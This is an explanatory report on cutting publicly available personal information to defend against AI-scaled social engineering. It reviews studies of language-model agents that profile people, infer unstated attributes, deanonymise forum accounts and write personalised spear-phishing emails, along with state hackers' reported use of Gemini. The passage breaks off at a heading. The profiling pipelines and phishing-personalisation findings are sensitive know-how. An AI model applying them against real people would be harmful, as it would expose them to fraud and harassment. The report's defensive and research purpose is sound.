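# Reducing publicly available information as a defence against AI-scaled social engineering

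## What attackers can learn in public, and the three ways to reduce it

Social engineering means deceiving someone into doing something harmful, such as paying a false invoice or giving up a password. It doesn't depend on a flaw in any computer. The attacker needs a story the victim will believe, and true details about the victim can help make one. Many of these details are public. Employers list their staff on websites, people describe their work and families on social media, and some companies sell home addresses and phone numbers to anyone who pays. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do both the research and the writing cheaply, which makes the old security advice to leave attackers less to find more important.

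Several older definitions in the *social engineering* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, cover only attempts to trick someone into revealing information. The definition in NIST's current digital-identity guidelines adds unauthorised access and fraud, so it also covers tricking an employee into paying the wrong account, even if the employee never reveals a password.

Phishing is social engineering by message. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Social engineering* describes phishing messages as seeming to come from a trusted source, often being sent widely, and pushing the recipient to share something sensitive, click a link or open an attachment. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Both use a pretext, an invented story that gives the recipient a reason to comply, such as an overdue bill, a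 locked account or a colleague stuck abroad. Personalisation means using true facts about the recipient in that story.

Before making contact, an attacker may research the target, a stage that security specialists call reconnaissance. Much of this research uses open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information from publicly accessible sources. The US intelligence agencies' definition, in the CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024), also includes commercially available information, so a record that anyone can buy counts as open. A person's or organisation's public attack surface is the set of facts that a stranger can find or buy and use against them.

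Hacking groups routinely do this research. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists examples. The criminal group FIN7 picked victims by filtering companies by revenue on ZoomInfo, a business-information service. North Korea's Lazarus Group studied public information about an organisation to aim spear phishing at particular departments and people. Another North Korean group, Kimsuky, collected organisation charts and press releases, and has used language models to gather information about possible targets. Some groups also use stolen copies of data, which deletion requests can't remove. Scattered Spider, for example, took employees' names from earlier data breaches, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Identity Information*.

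The richest source of information about a private individual is often a data broker, a company that sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Data brokers' customers include businesses, government agencies and other individuals (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, *Tutorial*, 2017). People-search sites are data brokers that let anyone look up a named person's address, phone number and relatives. NNEDV, the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, warns that these sites typically also show past addresses and link to the profiles of close relatives. According to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, one company, US Search, sold details of people's age, address history, relatives, neighbours, marriages and divorces, lawsuits, home value and email addresses.

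According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *FAQ*, buying a house, marrying, getting a driving licence or voting can be enough to put someone in these listings, because the brokers draw on public and semi-public records. Someone who has never had a social media account may still have a detailed profile for sale.

### What the reported losses count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from victims of online crime in the US and elsewhere. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for the year, with losses up 26% from 2024. The FTC collects fraud reports from consumers and from other organisations that share theirs. It received 3 million reports for 2025, with $15.9 billion in losses, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion in 2024. The two agencies' totals should not be added together, because one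 victim can report to both.

| Category, 2025 | Reports | Reported losses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing (FBI) | 191,561 | $216 million | Unsolicited emails, texts and calls, supposedly from a real company, that ask for personal, financial or login details |
| Business email compromise (FBI) | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | Unauthorised transfers of money, through hijacked email or other channels |
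| Government impersonation (FBI) | 32,424 | $798 million | Criminals who pose as officials to collect or extort money |
| AI-related (FBI) | 22,364 | $893 million | Complaints of any type that mention AI |
| Imposter scams (FTC) | over 1 million | $3.5 billion | Criminals who pose as someone else, including businesses (nearly $1 billion) and government (about $920 million) |

Reported phishing losses may look small because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. When a phishing email leads to a diverted payment, the loss may well be recorded as business email compromise instead. The average loss is about $1,100 per phishing complaint and about $123,000 per business email compromise complaint. The second figure is more relevant to an office that pays suppliers.

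Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-labelled losses. Only 135 business email compromise complaints mention AI, and their losses total $30 million, about 1% of all losses from that crime. But a complaint gets the AI label only if it mentions AI, and victims who thought a person wrote the email have no reason to mention it. The FBI interprets the gap between AI-labelled and total investment losses as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap would also appear if most of those scams used no AI, and complaint counts are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

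Many victims never report scams. An Associated Press investigation, published in Fortune as *What a fool I was* (2026), compared the $15.9 billion in reported scam losses with estimates of upwards of $500 billion a year. More importantly for this report, none of the FBI's categories records whether the criminal looked the victim up first. The figures therefore show the size of the problem that personalisation might be making worse, but not how much of it personalisation explains.

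### A county clerk and seven facts

A fictional county clerk in the United States keeps her county's land and marriage records. A stranger can learn seven things about her in an hour.

| Fact | Where a stranger might find it | Use in a deception | Use in harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name and post | County website | Identifies her as someone with access to records and payments | Identifies her as a target |
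| 2. Office email | County website | Delivers the message | Delivers abuse |
| 3. Mobile number | People-search site | Delivers a text or a call, away from the office's filters | Delivers threats at any hour |
| 4. Home address | People-search site, property records | Lends credibility to a message from a "bank" or "courier" | Leads to her door |
| 5. Spouse's name | People-search site, her own posts | Supports a fake family emergency | Extends the threat to her family |
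| 6. Deputy's name | County staff page | Supplies a colleague to impersonate | Little |
| 7. Supplier of the county's records system | Contract notices, the supplier's own publicity | Supplies a company to impersonate | None |

Hardly any of these facts is a secret, and a resident might have good reason to want several of them. The danger comes from putting them together, in a chain with six links:

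1. **A fact is public.** The county website gives the clerk's name, post and email, and a contract notice names the supplier.
2. **The attacker collects it.** A person or a program visits the pages and keeps what is useful.
3. **The attacker joins it to other facts.** The name and county match a people-search record, which connects the official to a mobile number, a house and a spouse. The staff page adds the deputy.
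4. **The joined facts become a pretext.** The supplier, so the story goes, is moving the county's records to a new server this weekend, and the deputy has already confirmed her own account.
5. **The attacker delivers it.** An email arrives at the office, and a text to the clerk's mobile follows it up.
6. **The clerk acts.** She types her password into a copy of the login page, or approves an invoice with new bank details.

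Real attacks sometimes return to an earlier stage. An attacker who lacks facts can telephone and ask for them. CISA's *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, describes callers who pose as a new employee or a repair worker, piece together what they hear, and use one person's answers to sound credible to the next. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's account of these attacks includes an "aftermath" phase, in which criminals use stolen accounts and information against other people. A criminal with access to the supplier's mailbox can reply within a genuine email thread without needing the county's website.

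Removing information directly affects the first link and indirectly affects the next three. When a fact is no longer public, attackers have less to collect and join, and the pretext gets vaguer. For example, the story might mention a "records system upgrade" without naming the supplier, a detail that would fit any county in the country. Delivery is mostly unaffected because the clerk needs a working office email address to do her job. The last link is unaffected, because if the vaguer story still convinces her, she loses as much as she would have lost to the more specific one.

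*Phishing attacks*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), groups defences into four layers. The first includes reducing what attackers can read about staff and suppliers, along with email filters and controls that make an organisation's address harder to fake. Later layers include checking requests and protecting logins. If a message asks for a payment or a change of bank details, staff confirm it by a second route, such as calling the supplier on a number already in the county's files. According to the guidance, some password managers recognise the real website and will not fill in a password on a fake one. The Canadian Centre recommends phishing-resistant login. One common form is a security key that works only with the genuine site, so a clerk who is fooled still cannot give the attacker a usable login.

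The quality of the attacker's story hardly matters to these checks. A payment rule, if people follow it, stops a well-researched fake invoice just as it stops a clumsy one. But the checks cover only the actions someone thought to protect. If the clerk emails a spreadsheet of residents' details to someone posing as a deputy, neither the security key nor the rule about bank details would stop it. Making the attacker's pretext vaguer would help in that case, as would a habit of confirming any unusual request by phone.

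### Two harms from the same data

Besides deception, people can use the clerk's data to find the clerk's home and harass or physically endanger them. A common step towards this is doxxing, which means publishing someone's private identifying details, usually to invite harassment. Government Security Group's *Doxing*, a page for British officials, gives home addresses as the typical example and describes the aim as harassing, silencing or threatening the person. The eSafety Commissioner's *Doxing*, from Australia's online safety regulator, adds that those responsible often urge others to join in, so the person who turns up at an address can be a stranger to the person who published it.

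Money is a poor measure of this harm because these victims mostly lose safety and peace of mind. In 2025, the FBI received 21,557 complaints of harassment or stalking, with reported losses of about $28 million, and 4,826 complaints of threats of violence, with reported losses of about $10 million, compared with billions lost to fraud.

The chain is shorter here, too. A visitor with a grievance needs the clerk's name, her post and her home address. The visitor needs no pretext, and the clerk does not have to believe or do anything. Every defence at the sixth link, such as a security key, is therefore useless against this threat. Removing her address is one of the few measures that can reduce the danger. A fraudster who cannot find the clerk's mobile number can write to her office instead, but a visitor who wants to stand outside her house has no substitute for the address.

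That makes removing an address both more valuable and more fragile. If the address disappears completely, the attack fails, but one surviving copy on an obscure site may be all a determined searcher needs. A later section covers how much deletion removes and the laws that hide some officials' addresses. Taking the supplier's name off the web, by contrast, might spoil a pretext but would not make the clerk safer at home. Evidence that a defence reduces one harm is therefore weak evidence that it reduces the other.

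### Three ways to leave less to find

The first defence is to delete the records that data brokers hold. The clerk can send each broker an opt-out request herself or pay a removal service to send the requests for her. Opting out removes the broker's listing but not the property and voting records used to build it.

She can also publish less about herself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises limiting both personal and professional information on social media, and she can do this for her own posts without anyone's permission. Relatives, friends and former employers also publish things about her, and she can only ask them to stop.

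The third defence is organisational opacity, which means an organisation deliberately limits what it publishes about its staff, structure and suppliers. The NCSC suggests asking what visitors to a website need to know and which details are unnecessary but useful to an attacker. It also tells organisations to watch what their partners and suppliers give away about them. MITRE ATT&CK recommends minimising the amount and sensitivity of data available to outsiders, because reconnaissance happens largely outside the target's own systems, where the target cannot block it or easily see it.

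A private company can greatly reduce the information it makes public at modest cost. A county can do less because the public needs some of the seven facts. Residents are entitled to know who keeps their land records and how to reach that person, and taxpayers have an interest in which firm has the contract for the records system.

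## How language models turn scattered facts into a profile of a target

A patient person could always have put the clerk's seven facts together, but few attackers would spend an hour on one county official. An agent, a language model that searches the web and opens pages by itself until it has an answer, can do the same research in seconds or minutes. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) showed early on that a model could help with reconnaissance, and researchers have since measured most parts of the process.

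Turning scattered facts into a profile involves eight functions. Attackers can skip some and repeat others, but each function fails in a different way, which affects what removing public information can achieve.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A name, an email address or just an employer | Someone to research | The identifier is old, or several people share it |
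| Search | The identifier | Pages and records that may mention the person | The page sits behind a login or an unclear link |
| Match | Results about people with similar names | The results that concern this person | Namesakes, or two people's details merged into one |
| Extract | The matched pages | A list of stated facts | Stale records, missed items, invented details |
| Infer | Posts and stated facts | Facts the person never stated, such as age or income | Too little text, so the model falls back on stereotypes |
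| Link | An anonymous account and a pool of named people | A probable name for the account | The right person is not in the pool |
| Rank | Profiles of many people | An order in which to approach them | Old job titles, wrong guesses about who has access |
| Choose a pretext | One profile | A story and a supposed sender | Invented details that the target knows are false |

### From one identifier to a list of facts

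An attacker can begin without the clerk's name. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) gave agents only the names of ten leading universities and had them find the computer science professors and their contact details. The best GPT-4o agent, which could search and follow links within a site, correctly named 570 professors. It found email addresses for 95.9% of them, offices for 91.2%, personal web pages for 77.7% and phone numbers for 71.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named more professors (612) but found phone numbers for a smaller share of them (62.4%). Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the task.

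These rates are a little generous, because the researchers asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any of the answers matched what was online. An attacker who gets several different phone numbers still has to work out which is right. Professors are also easy to look up, because universities want people to find them. But the models date from July 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

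Many of the errors came from matching details to the wrong person. Agents that could read only the short extracts on a results page mixed up different professors' contact details, because one extract often covers several people. Opening the page itself solved much of this. Without any web access, Claude produced 1,384 professors' names, of which only 795 were correct. When the researchers asked for the names of professors' students, GPT-4o followed links that might lead to a list, while Claude tended to stop unless the link had a clear label, and it failed to get the list from 10% of the professors' sites. Putting a staff page three clicks deep therefore protects an organisation only if the attacker's agent stops searching early.

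Outdated records are harder to spot. Kim and colleagues repeated their queries partly because phone numbers change and are difficult to verify. A people-search site might list three women with the clerk's name, one at an address she left years ago. The county and her approximate age would probably identify the right woman, but an old mobile number could still end up in the profile.

Once the agent has the right pages, extracting facts from them is the easy part. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) built profiles of 14 participants from LinkedIn and Facebook and asked each participant to check their own. Of the facts the system extracted, 97.9% were correct, and it found 96.6% of those it should have found. The second figure may be too high, since participants could report only the omissions they noticed. One participant with an unusually full profile accounted for 20 of the 25 omissions,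 so a model can still miss facts on a long page. Larger models tend to extract personal information more successfully, according to *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024).

### Facts that nobody stated

Language models can infer personal details that people never state, which researchers call attribute inference. Someone who writes about rent, part-time shifts and essay deadlines, for example, gives a fair idea of their age and income. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) summarises earlier work in which models inferred location, occupation or ethnicity from everyday conversation, and worked out where ordinary-looking photographs were taken.

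*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that profiled 250 active Reddit users from their posts and comments, an average of 857 each. The system read the posts in batches of ten and kept a running profile, resolving contradictions as it went. When one user worried about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, the system took this as a clue to the user's height. It inferred an average of 86 attributes per user and rated its confidence in each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and judged every one with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 to be correct, which covered about 98% of the sample. But they had no independent record of who the users were, so they could judge only whether an inference fitted the posts, not whether it was true.

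The same team also tested models on Twitter accounts whose owners' details were public. The researchers masked names, places, organisations and numbers in the tweets, and models still inferred attributes with 82% to 91% accuracy. Another copy of GPT-4 graded the inferences about celebrities using its training data. Accuracy was slightly higher for academics and doctoral students, whose details the researchers checked by hand on their homepages.

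*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a different design, which records the posts behind each inference. The system was correct about 86.7% of the time on eight attributes of synthetic users, and 84.6% of the time on the age and sex of 208 real Reddit users. The marking was sometimes lenient. For example, naming the right country could count as correct when the true answer was a city.

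Du and colleagues say their system works less well on people who post little. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) showed that models can fetch an account and infer its owner's demographics, but Casoria and Romano point out that when the signals were minimal, the models were guessing, with systematic bias. If the clerk has written only three posts, a model's account of her interests may be little more than a stereotype of a county clerk. Still, automated profiles are often good enough to use. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Heiding and colleagues, covered in the next section, in which automated profiles were comprehensive for 88% of targets.

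### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Suppose the clerk also has an anonymous account on a forum, where she complains about the county's records system. An attacker who connected the account to her would learn the supplier's name and what annoys her about the product, which is most of the information needed for a pretext.

Lermen and colleagues tested how often models can make that connection, using a four-step method. First, a model summarises what an account's posts reveal about its owner. A similarity search then compares that summary with the summaries of all the candidates and returns a shortlist. Next, a stronger model reasons about the shortlist and picks the best match, or none. Finally, the system gives its choice a confidence score, so that an attacker can act only on the surest matches.

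The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, then searched those accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, their system found 45.1% of the people. An older technique, designed for structured data such as film ratings, found 0.1%. Similarity search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from reasoning about the shortlist it produced. In a separate test, an agent with open web access tried to name 338 Hacker News users from anonymised descriptions. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest.

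All these people had at some point linked their forum account to their LinkedIn profile, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. People who are trying to hide presumably reveal less. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may therefore be too high, although they expect the rate of wrong answers to be similar for such people. They also tested their agent on a harder case, partly redacted transcripts of interviews with scientists. It appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

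People who write more are much easier to identify. In an experiment that linked the same users across different film forums, the system identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of answers correct in each case. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifiable and entered their inferred attributes into LinkedIn's search filters, which left fewer than five candidates for each. Location, occupation, education and gender were enough to single out one user.

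### Ranking targets and choosing a pretext

Ranking targets is the least tested function. None of these studies measured whether a model can tell which of 500 employees is most worth deceiving. Casoria and Romano came closest. Their system guessed how much access each participant had within their organisation, and participants rated those guesses 4.57 out of 5 on average. In practice, attackers rely heavily on job titles to choose targets. Casoria and Romano list campaigns by Scattered Spider and UNC6040, which looked up people's roles and then made deceptive phone calls to IT help desks, and by North Korean groups that posed as recruiters to reach software developers and defence staff. The clerk would rank high because of her position, which the county has to publish.

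There is more evidence on pretexts. Casoria and Romano gave each participant 12 questions about how someone might approach them, with four options per question drawn from their own profile. The system predicted the participant's first choice 52% of the time, about double the rate expected by chance. It did better on tone and language than on personal interests, perhaps because writing style is consistent across posts while interests appear only occasionally. But participants ranked options in a questionnaire, and nobody tried to deceive them.

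Using only social media, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, collected 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. They extracted details such as locations, relationships and recent events, and had models write about 18,000 spear-phishing emails, which they did not send. The generated emails were more personalised than about 4,000 real phishing emails, and human readers found them less suspicious.

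The researchers estimated that an attacker needs 10 to 15 posts. They based this on how quickly new posts stop adding information, so it is an estimate of when a profile is nearly complete rather than of how many posts it takes to fool someone. Later posts still added roughly 0.6 new named people, places or other items each, on average.

An average profile contained eight or nine named people, places and organisations. The emails contained between 17 and 50, and the models had made up most of them. Only one or two details in each email, such as a musical hobby or a recent trip, were true of the recipient. Removing half of what someone has posted may therefore make little difference to a message that needed only one true fact. The invented names are also a weakness, because the recipient would notice a colleague who doesn't exist.

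Kim and colleagues also tested pretexts, this time starting from only an email address. Sixty people read messages that models had personalised for them and reported what they would do. Web search raised the share who said they would click the link from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o, and from 21.7% to 26.7% for Claude, an increase of three people. The choice of sender may matter as much as the personal facts, since the highest figure, 46.7%, came from an email whose supposed sender belonged to a different institution from the recipient's. The researchers suggest that people are less familiar with other organisations' addresses and so less likely to notice a fake.

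For one of the emails, 11 of the 27 professionals outside academia said that none of the details fitted them, while no more than four of the 33 academic researchers said this about any email. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to universities and laboratories publishing their members' projects and papers. The groups were small and differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the idea that publishing less about staff leads to worse pretexts.

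### What attackers have done with models

Google can see some of this happening because attackers use its model, Gemini. In its February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers becoming more productive at reconnaissance and social engineering in the last quarter of 2025. News coverage of that edition gives examples for several of the functions:

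- **Searching.** A group known as UNC6148 looked for victims' email addresses and account details as the first step of a phishing campaign, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.
- **Profiling individuals.** The Chinese-linked group TEMP.Hex compiled detailed information on particular people, including some in Pakistan, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.
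- **Ranking.** The North Korean group UNC2970, which usually poses as corporate recruiters, combined open-source intelligence on defence companies and mapped specific technical jobs there. The passage appears in Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks*.
- **Choosing a pretext.** The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would lure the target, according to a news item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

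By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a move from early experiments with generative models to "industrial-scale" use. It drew on Gemini, its own research and investigations of break-ins carried out by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

These reports are good evidence that real attackers hand these tasks to models, but much weaker evidence about results. Google said it saw no direct targeting as a result of TEMP.Hex's research, although the group's campaign included similar targets in Pakistan soon afterwards. The published examples do not show how many messages succeeded, or whether the same groups would have done worse with human researchers. They also leave out attackers who run a model on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them. Most of the named groups work for governments and have the staff to research targets by hand. An ordinary criminal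 who wants to defraud a county may gain more from a model's help, but these reports contain little about such people.

### How a deleted fact comes back

A fact that someone has deleted can return in two ways: the attacker finds another copy, or works it out from what is left.

Khan and colleagues tested the second route. From each of their two datasets, they chose 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, deleted the posts it had relied on, rebuilt the profiles from scratch and repeated the inferences. The system still succeeded 73.3% of the time on the Reddit data and 66.4% on the synthetic data. When they deleted the same number of random posts instead, it succeeded 88.3% and 80.9% of the time, so deleting the relevant posts lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points more than random deletion. The Reddit test covered only age and sex, and some of the surviving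 inferences may have been luck, since a blind guess at someone's sex is right about half the time. The researchers attribute the surviving inferences to substitute clues in long histories, and say a person may need several rounds of checking and rewriting to remove them.

The revealing posts made up a median of about 3% of a Reddit user's history, so deleting them is practical for someone who knows which ones they are. Tools that look only for names and cities will miss many of these posts. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), these tools do little against implicit clues, such as a landmark that identifies the city.

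An attacker sometimes needs very little inference, as the clerk's office email shows. Suppose the county takes her address off its website but leaves her deputy's, which consists of a first initial and a surname. Anyone who knows the clerk's name can now work out her address. If the county removes the deputy's address too, an old press release or a reply to a resident would still reveal the format. The only real uncertainty is whether a colleague shares her initial and surname, in which case her address might not follow the pattern. An attacker can recover the supplier's name just as easily, for example from a job advertisement that asks for experience with its software. Her spouse's name may be on the deed to their house, which is among the records she keeps.

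A model can't infer her mobile number or home address from her name or job, as it can her office email, so an attacker has to find a copy. Deleting the number and address can therefore work where deleting the email cannot, as long as no broker, public register or stolen database still has them.

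## How much personal details add to a deceptive message

Deleting a fact can prevent only the deceptions that depended on it. Suppose a message that uses facts about its targets deceives 10 in every 100 people, and one that uses none deceives 6. An attacker who loses all the facts can still deceive 6 people, so removal prevents 4 of the 10 deceptions. In general, if a personalised message succeeds at rate *p* and a generic one at rate *g*, perfect removal prevents at most a fraction 1 − *g*/*p* of the successes. Researchers have measured both rates several times, but in most of their experiments the personalised message also had a different story or a more plausible sender, which accounts for some of the difference.

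### A field test that began with email addresses

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, measured both rates in real inboxes at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. They started with only 7,741 staff email addresses. Web searches found information linked to 4,010 of them (51.8%). An attacker who also searched by name would presumably have found more.

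For each person with information online, small language models running on the researchers' own hardware read the top five search results, wrote a profile, picked the most suitable of 12 invented senders and wrote an email. This cost about three cents per person. Most of the emails were conference invitations, offers to collaborate or similar university business. A researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand from the same kind of material, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a fake password reset for the university's file-sharing service or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

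| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0% because, for that figure, they divide by emails sent rather than delivered. They report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74, which matches the result for all personalised emails, including the 99 written by hand. For the model-written emails alone, the factor is about 2.6.

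Even 2.6 is too high an estimate of what the facts added, because the comparison is between different groups of people. Most of the generic emails went to staff with nothing online, who clicked on generic emails less often (3.6%) than staff with an online trace did (5.9%). The staff with nothing online probably included more old or neglected accounts, since about 17% of the emails to them failed to arrive, compared with 4% of the personalised ones.

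The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click. The personalised emails were clicked about 1.8 times as often, though with only 32 clicks on the generic emails, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5. By the formula, perfect removal of online information would have prevented about 44% of the clicks on personalised emails, or between 20% and 60% allowing for chance.

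The topics differed too, and a conference invitation is more pleasant to receive than a password warning. Topic alone can change the click rate a great deal. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 68,742 simulated phishing emails to staff at 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries. The click rate was 3% when the email warned of a compromised account and 12% when it offered something recipients might miss out on. Some of the factor of 1.8 may therefore come from the invitation rather than from information about the recipient.

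Other features of the experiment could have led it to underestimate the gain from personal details. The researcher who wrote by hand got more than twice as many clicks as the models from similar information, so a stronger model may well do better than the small ones tested. If every attacker wrote as well as that researcher, personal details would add more, and removing them could prevent up to about three quarters of the clicks. The university had also told staff to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered all the click rates.

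### Longer profiles, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the people with information online into three groups by the length of the profiles that the models wrote, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process).

| Profile length | Clicked on personalised email | Clicked on generic email | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 476 tokens) | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium (477 to 656) | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
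| Long (over 656) | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

Personalisation had almost no effect on the people the models had found the most information about. The generic rates are based on only 10 to 12 clicks each, so the factors calculated from them are rough, but the fall from 12% to 6% on personalised emails is far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers' explanation is that a model given a short profile repeats its few facts, while a model given a long one paraphrases and drifts away from the person. In the long-profile group, 70% of emails contained almost none of the profile's most frequent words, against 65% in the short-profile group and 62% in the medium one. These differences are small compared with the halving of the click rate. Another possibility is that people with long profiles tend to be established academics, who get many unsolicited conference invitations and have learned to ignore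 them. The generic emails cannot settle this because neither was a conference invitation.

This evidence gives no reason to expect that trimming a long profile to a short one would reduce clicks. The gain from personal details seems to come from the first few facts, which is consistent with Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues' finding that their generated emails contained only one or two true details each. To reduce clicks, an employee would have to remove nearly everything that a search can connect to their email address, and a clerk whose name and job title are on the county website can't do that.

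### Which workplace details help

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of personal detail in phishing emails. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant supplied their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name, and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. Four emails failed to generate, leaving 1,436 for the participants to judge.

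Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was, from 0 to 100, and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

| Level | What the model knew | Average rating | Would open the link | Odds ratio against level 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% | |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% | 1.41 (0.94 to 2.11) |
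| 3 | Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% | 1.39 (0.92 to 2.08) |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% | 2.29 (1.52 to 3.43) |

The odds of opening a link are the chance of opening it divided by the chance of not opening it. An odds ratio compares the odds in two conditions, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The intervals for levels 2 and 3 include 1, so those details may have had no effect on intentions. Only level 4 is clearly different. Its odds ratio calculated from the raw percentages is about 1.6. The published 2.29 is larger because it estimates the change for a given person, and people varied widely in how readily they would click.

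The coworker and the project always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. There is slight evidence that the coworker matters, and that how the email uses the name matters too. In 300 of the 358 level-4 emails, the model invented a named sender who mentioned the coworker in the text, and participants would have opened the link in 47.3% of these. The published totals imply a rate of about 21% for the other 58, lower than for emails that mentioned only the employer. The researchers did not assign senders at random, and 58 emails is a small sample, but those emails drew on exactly the same facts as the other 300.

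Among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at detail level 1 to 28% at level 4, and the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. An employee who deletes a phishing email is safe, but the security team doesn't find out and can't warn colleagues who received one too.

### When the details are wrong

After the ratings, participants explained what had and had not convinced them in their highest-rated and lowest-rated emails. They commented favourably on personal details and relevance to their work 220 times, and unfavourably 109 times. The unfavourable comments were mostly about wrong or vague details. One participant noticed a request for lesson plans and wrote, "I don't do lesson plans." Another said they had no events coordination team, and others complained that an email mentioned a conference or a purpose without giving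 specifics.

Participants had supplied the facts themselves, so most of these mistakes must have come from what GPT-4o added. A real attacker would also introduce mistakes, such as an old job title or the employer of someone with the same name. A generic email avoids this risk because it makes hardly any claims the recipient can check.

Some emails failed because of things that public information rarely reveals. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were unfavourable. One participant would look in Microsoft Teams rather than follow an emailed link to a document, and another would have expected a phone call. The action requested in the email also drew more suspicion (123 comments) than trust (38), especially when it involved giving a password or sensitive documents.

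Partial removal might therefore help in a way the formula doesn't include. Suppose the clerk's county stops naming its records supplier. A model writing to her can leave the supplier out, which makes the story vaguer, or guess, in which case she might notice that the county has never used that company. But participants in this survey were looking for faults in emails they knew were fake. None of these experiments deliberately sent people wrong details and counted the clicks, so the size of the effect in a busy inbox is unknown.

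### Twelve per cent against fifty-four

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues report the most striking figures in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They divided 101 people, recruited around universities, into four groups of about 25 and sent each person one email.

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Control, adapted from spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
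| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The gap between 12% and 54% shows that a good phishing email works better than a poor one, but not how much personalisation contributes, because the control email and the AI emails also differed in topic, writing, supposed sender and the reason they gave for clicking. For the control email, the researchers took the text of spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. For the AI emails, they used a prompt of more than 2,000 characters, refined over many tests and based on established persuasion techniques.

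The expert-written email did as well as emails for which an AI agent had researched each recipient's projects, interests and collaborators. According to the first version of *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), everyone in the expert email group received the same invitation to join a research project open to students of all backgrounds. The experts needed to know only that the recipients were students or researchers.

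That result suggests that individual research adds little once the story suits the group, but the evidence is weak. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of more than 25 percentage points. The expert emails also benefited from a formatting error that expanded the link in 11 of the 24. Of the people who received those 11, 72% clicked, compared with about 38% of the rest. Among participants who explained their reactions, about 40% in the AI groups said that personalisation made them trust the email more, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

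Participants had also agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they had some reason to expect a message. They had told the researchers their university and field, which gave the AI agent information to start from. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how many strangers would click.

### Changing one thing at a time

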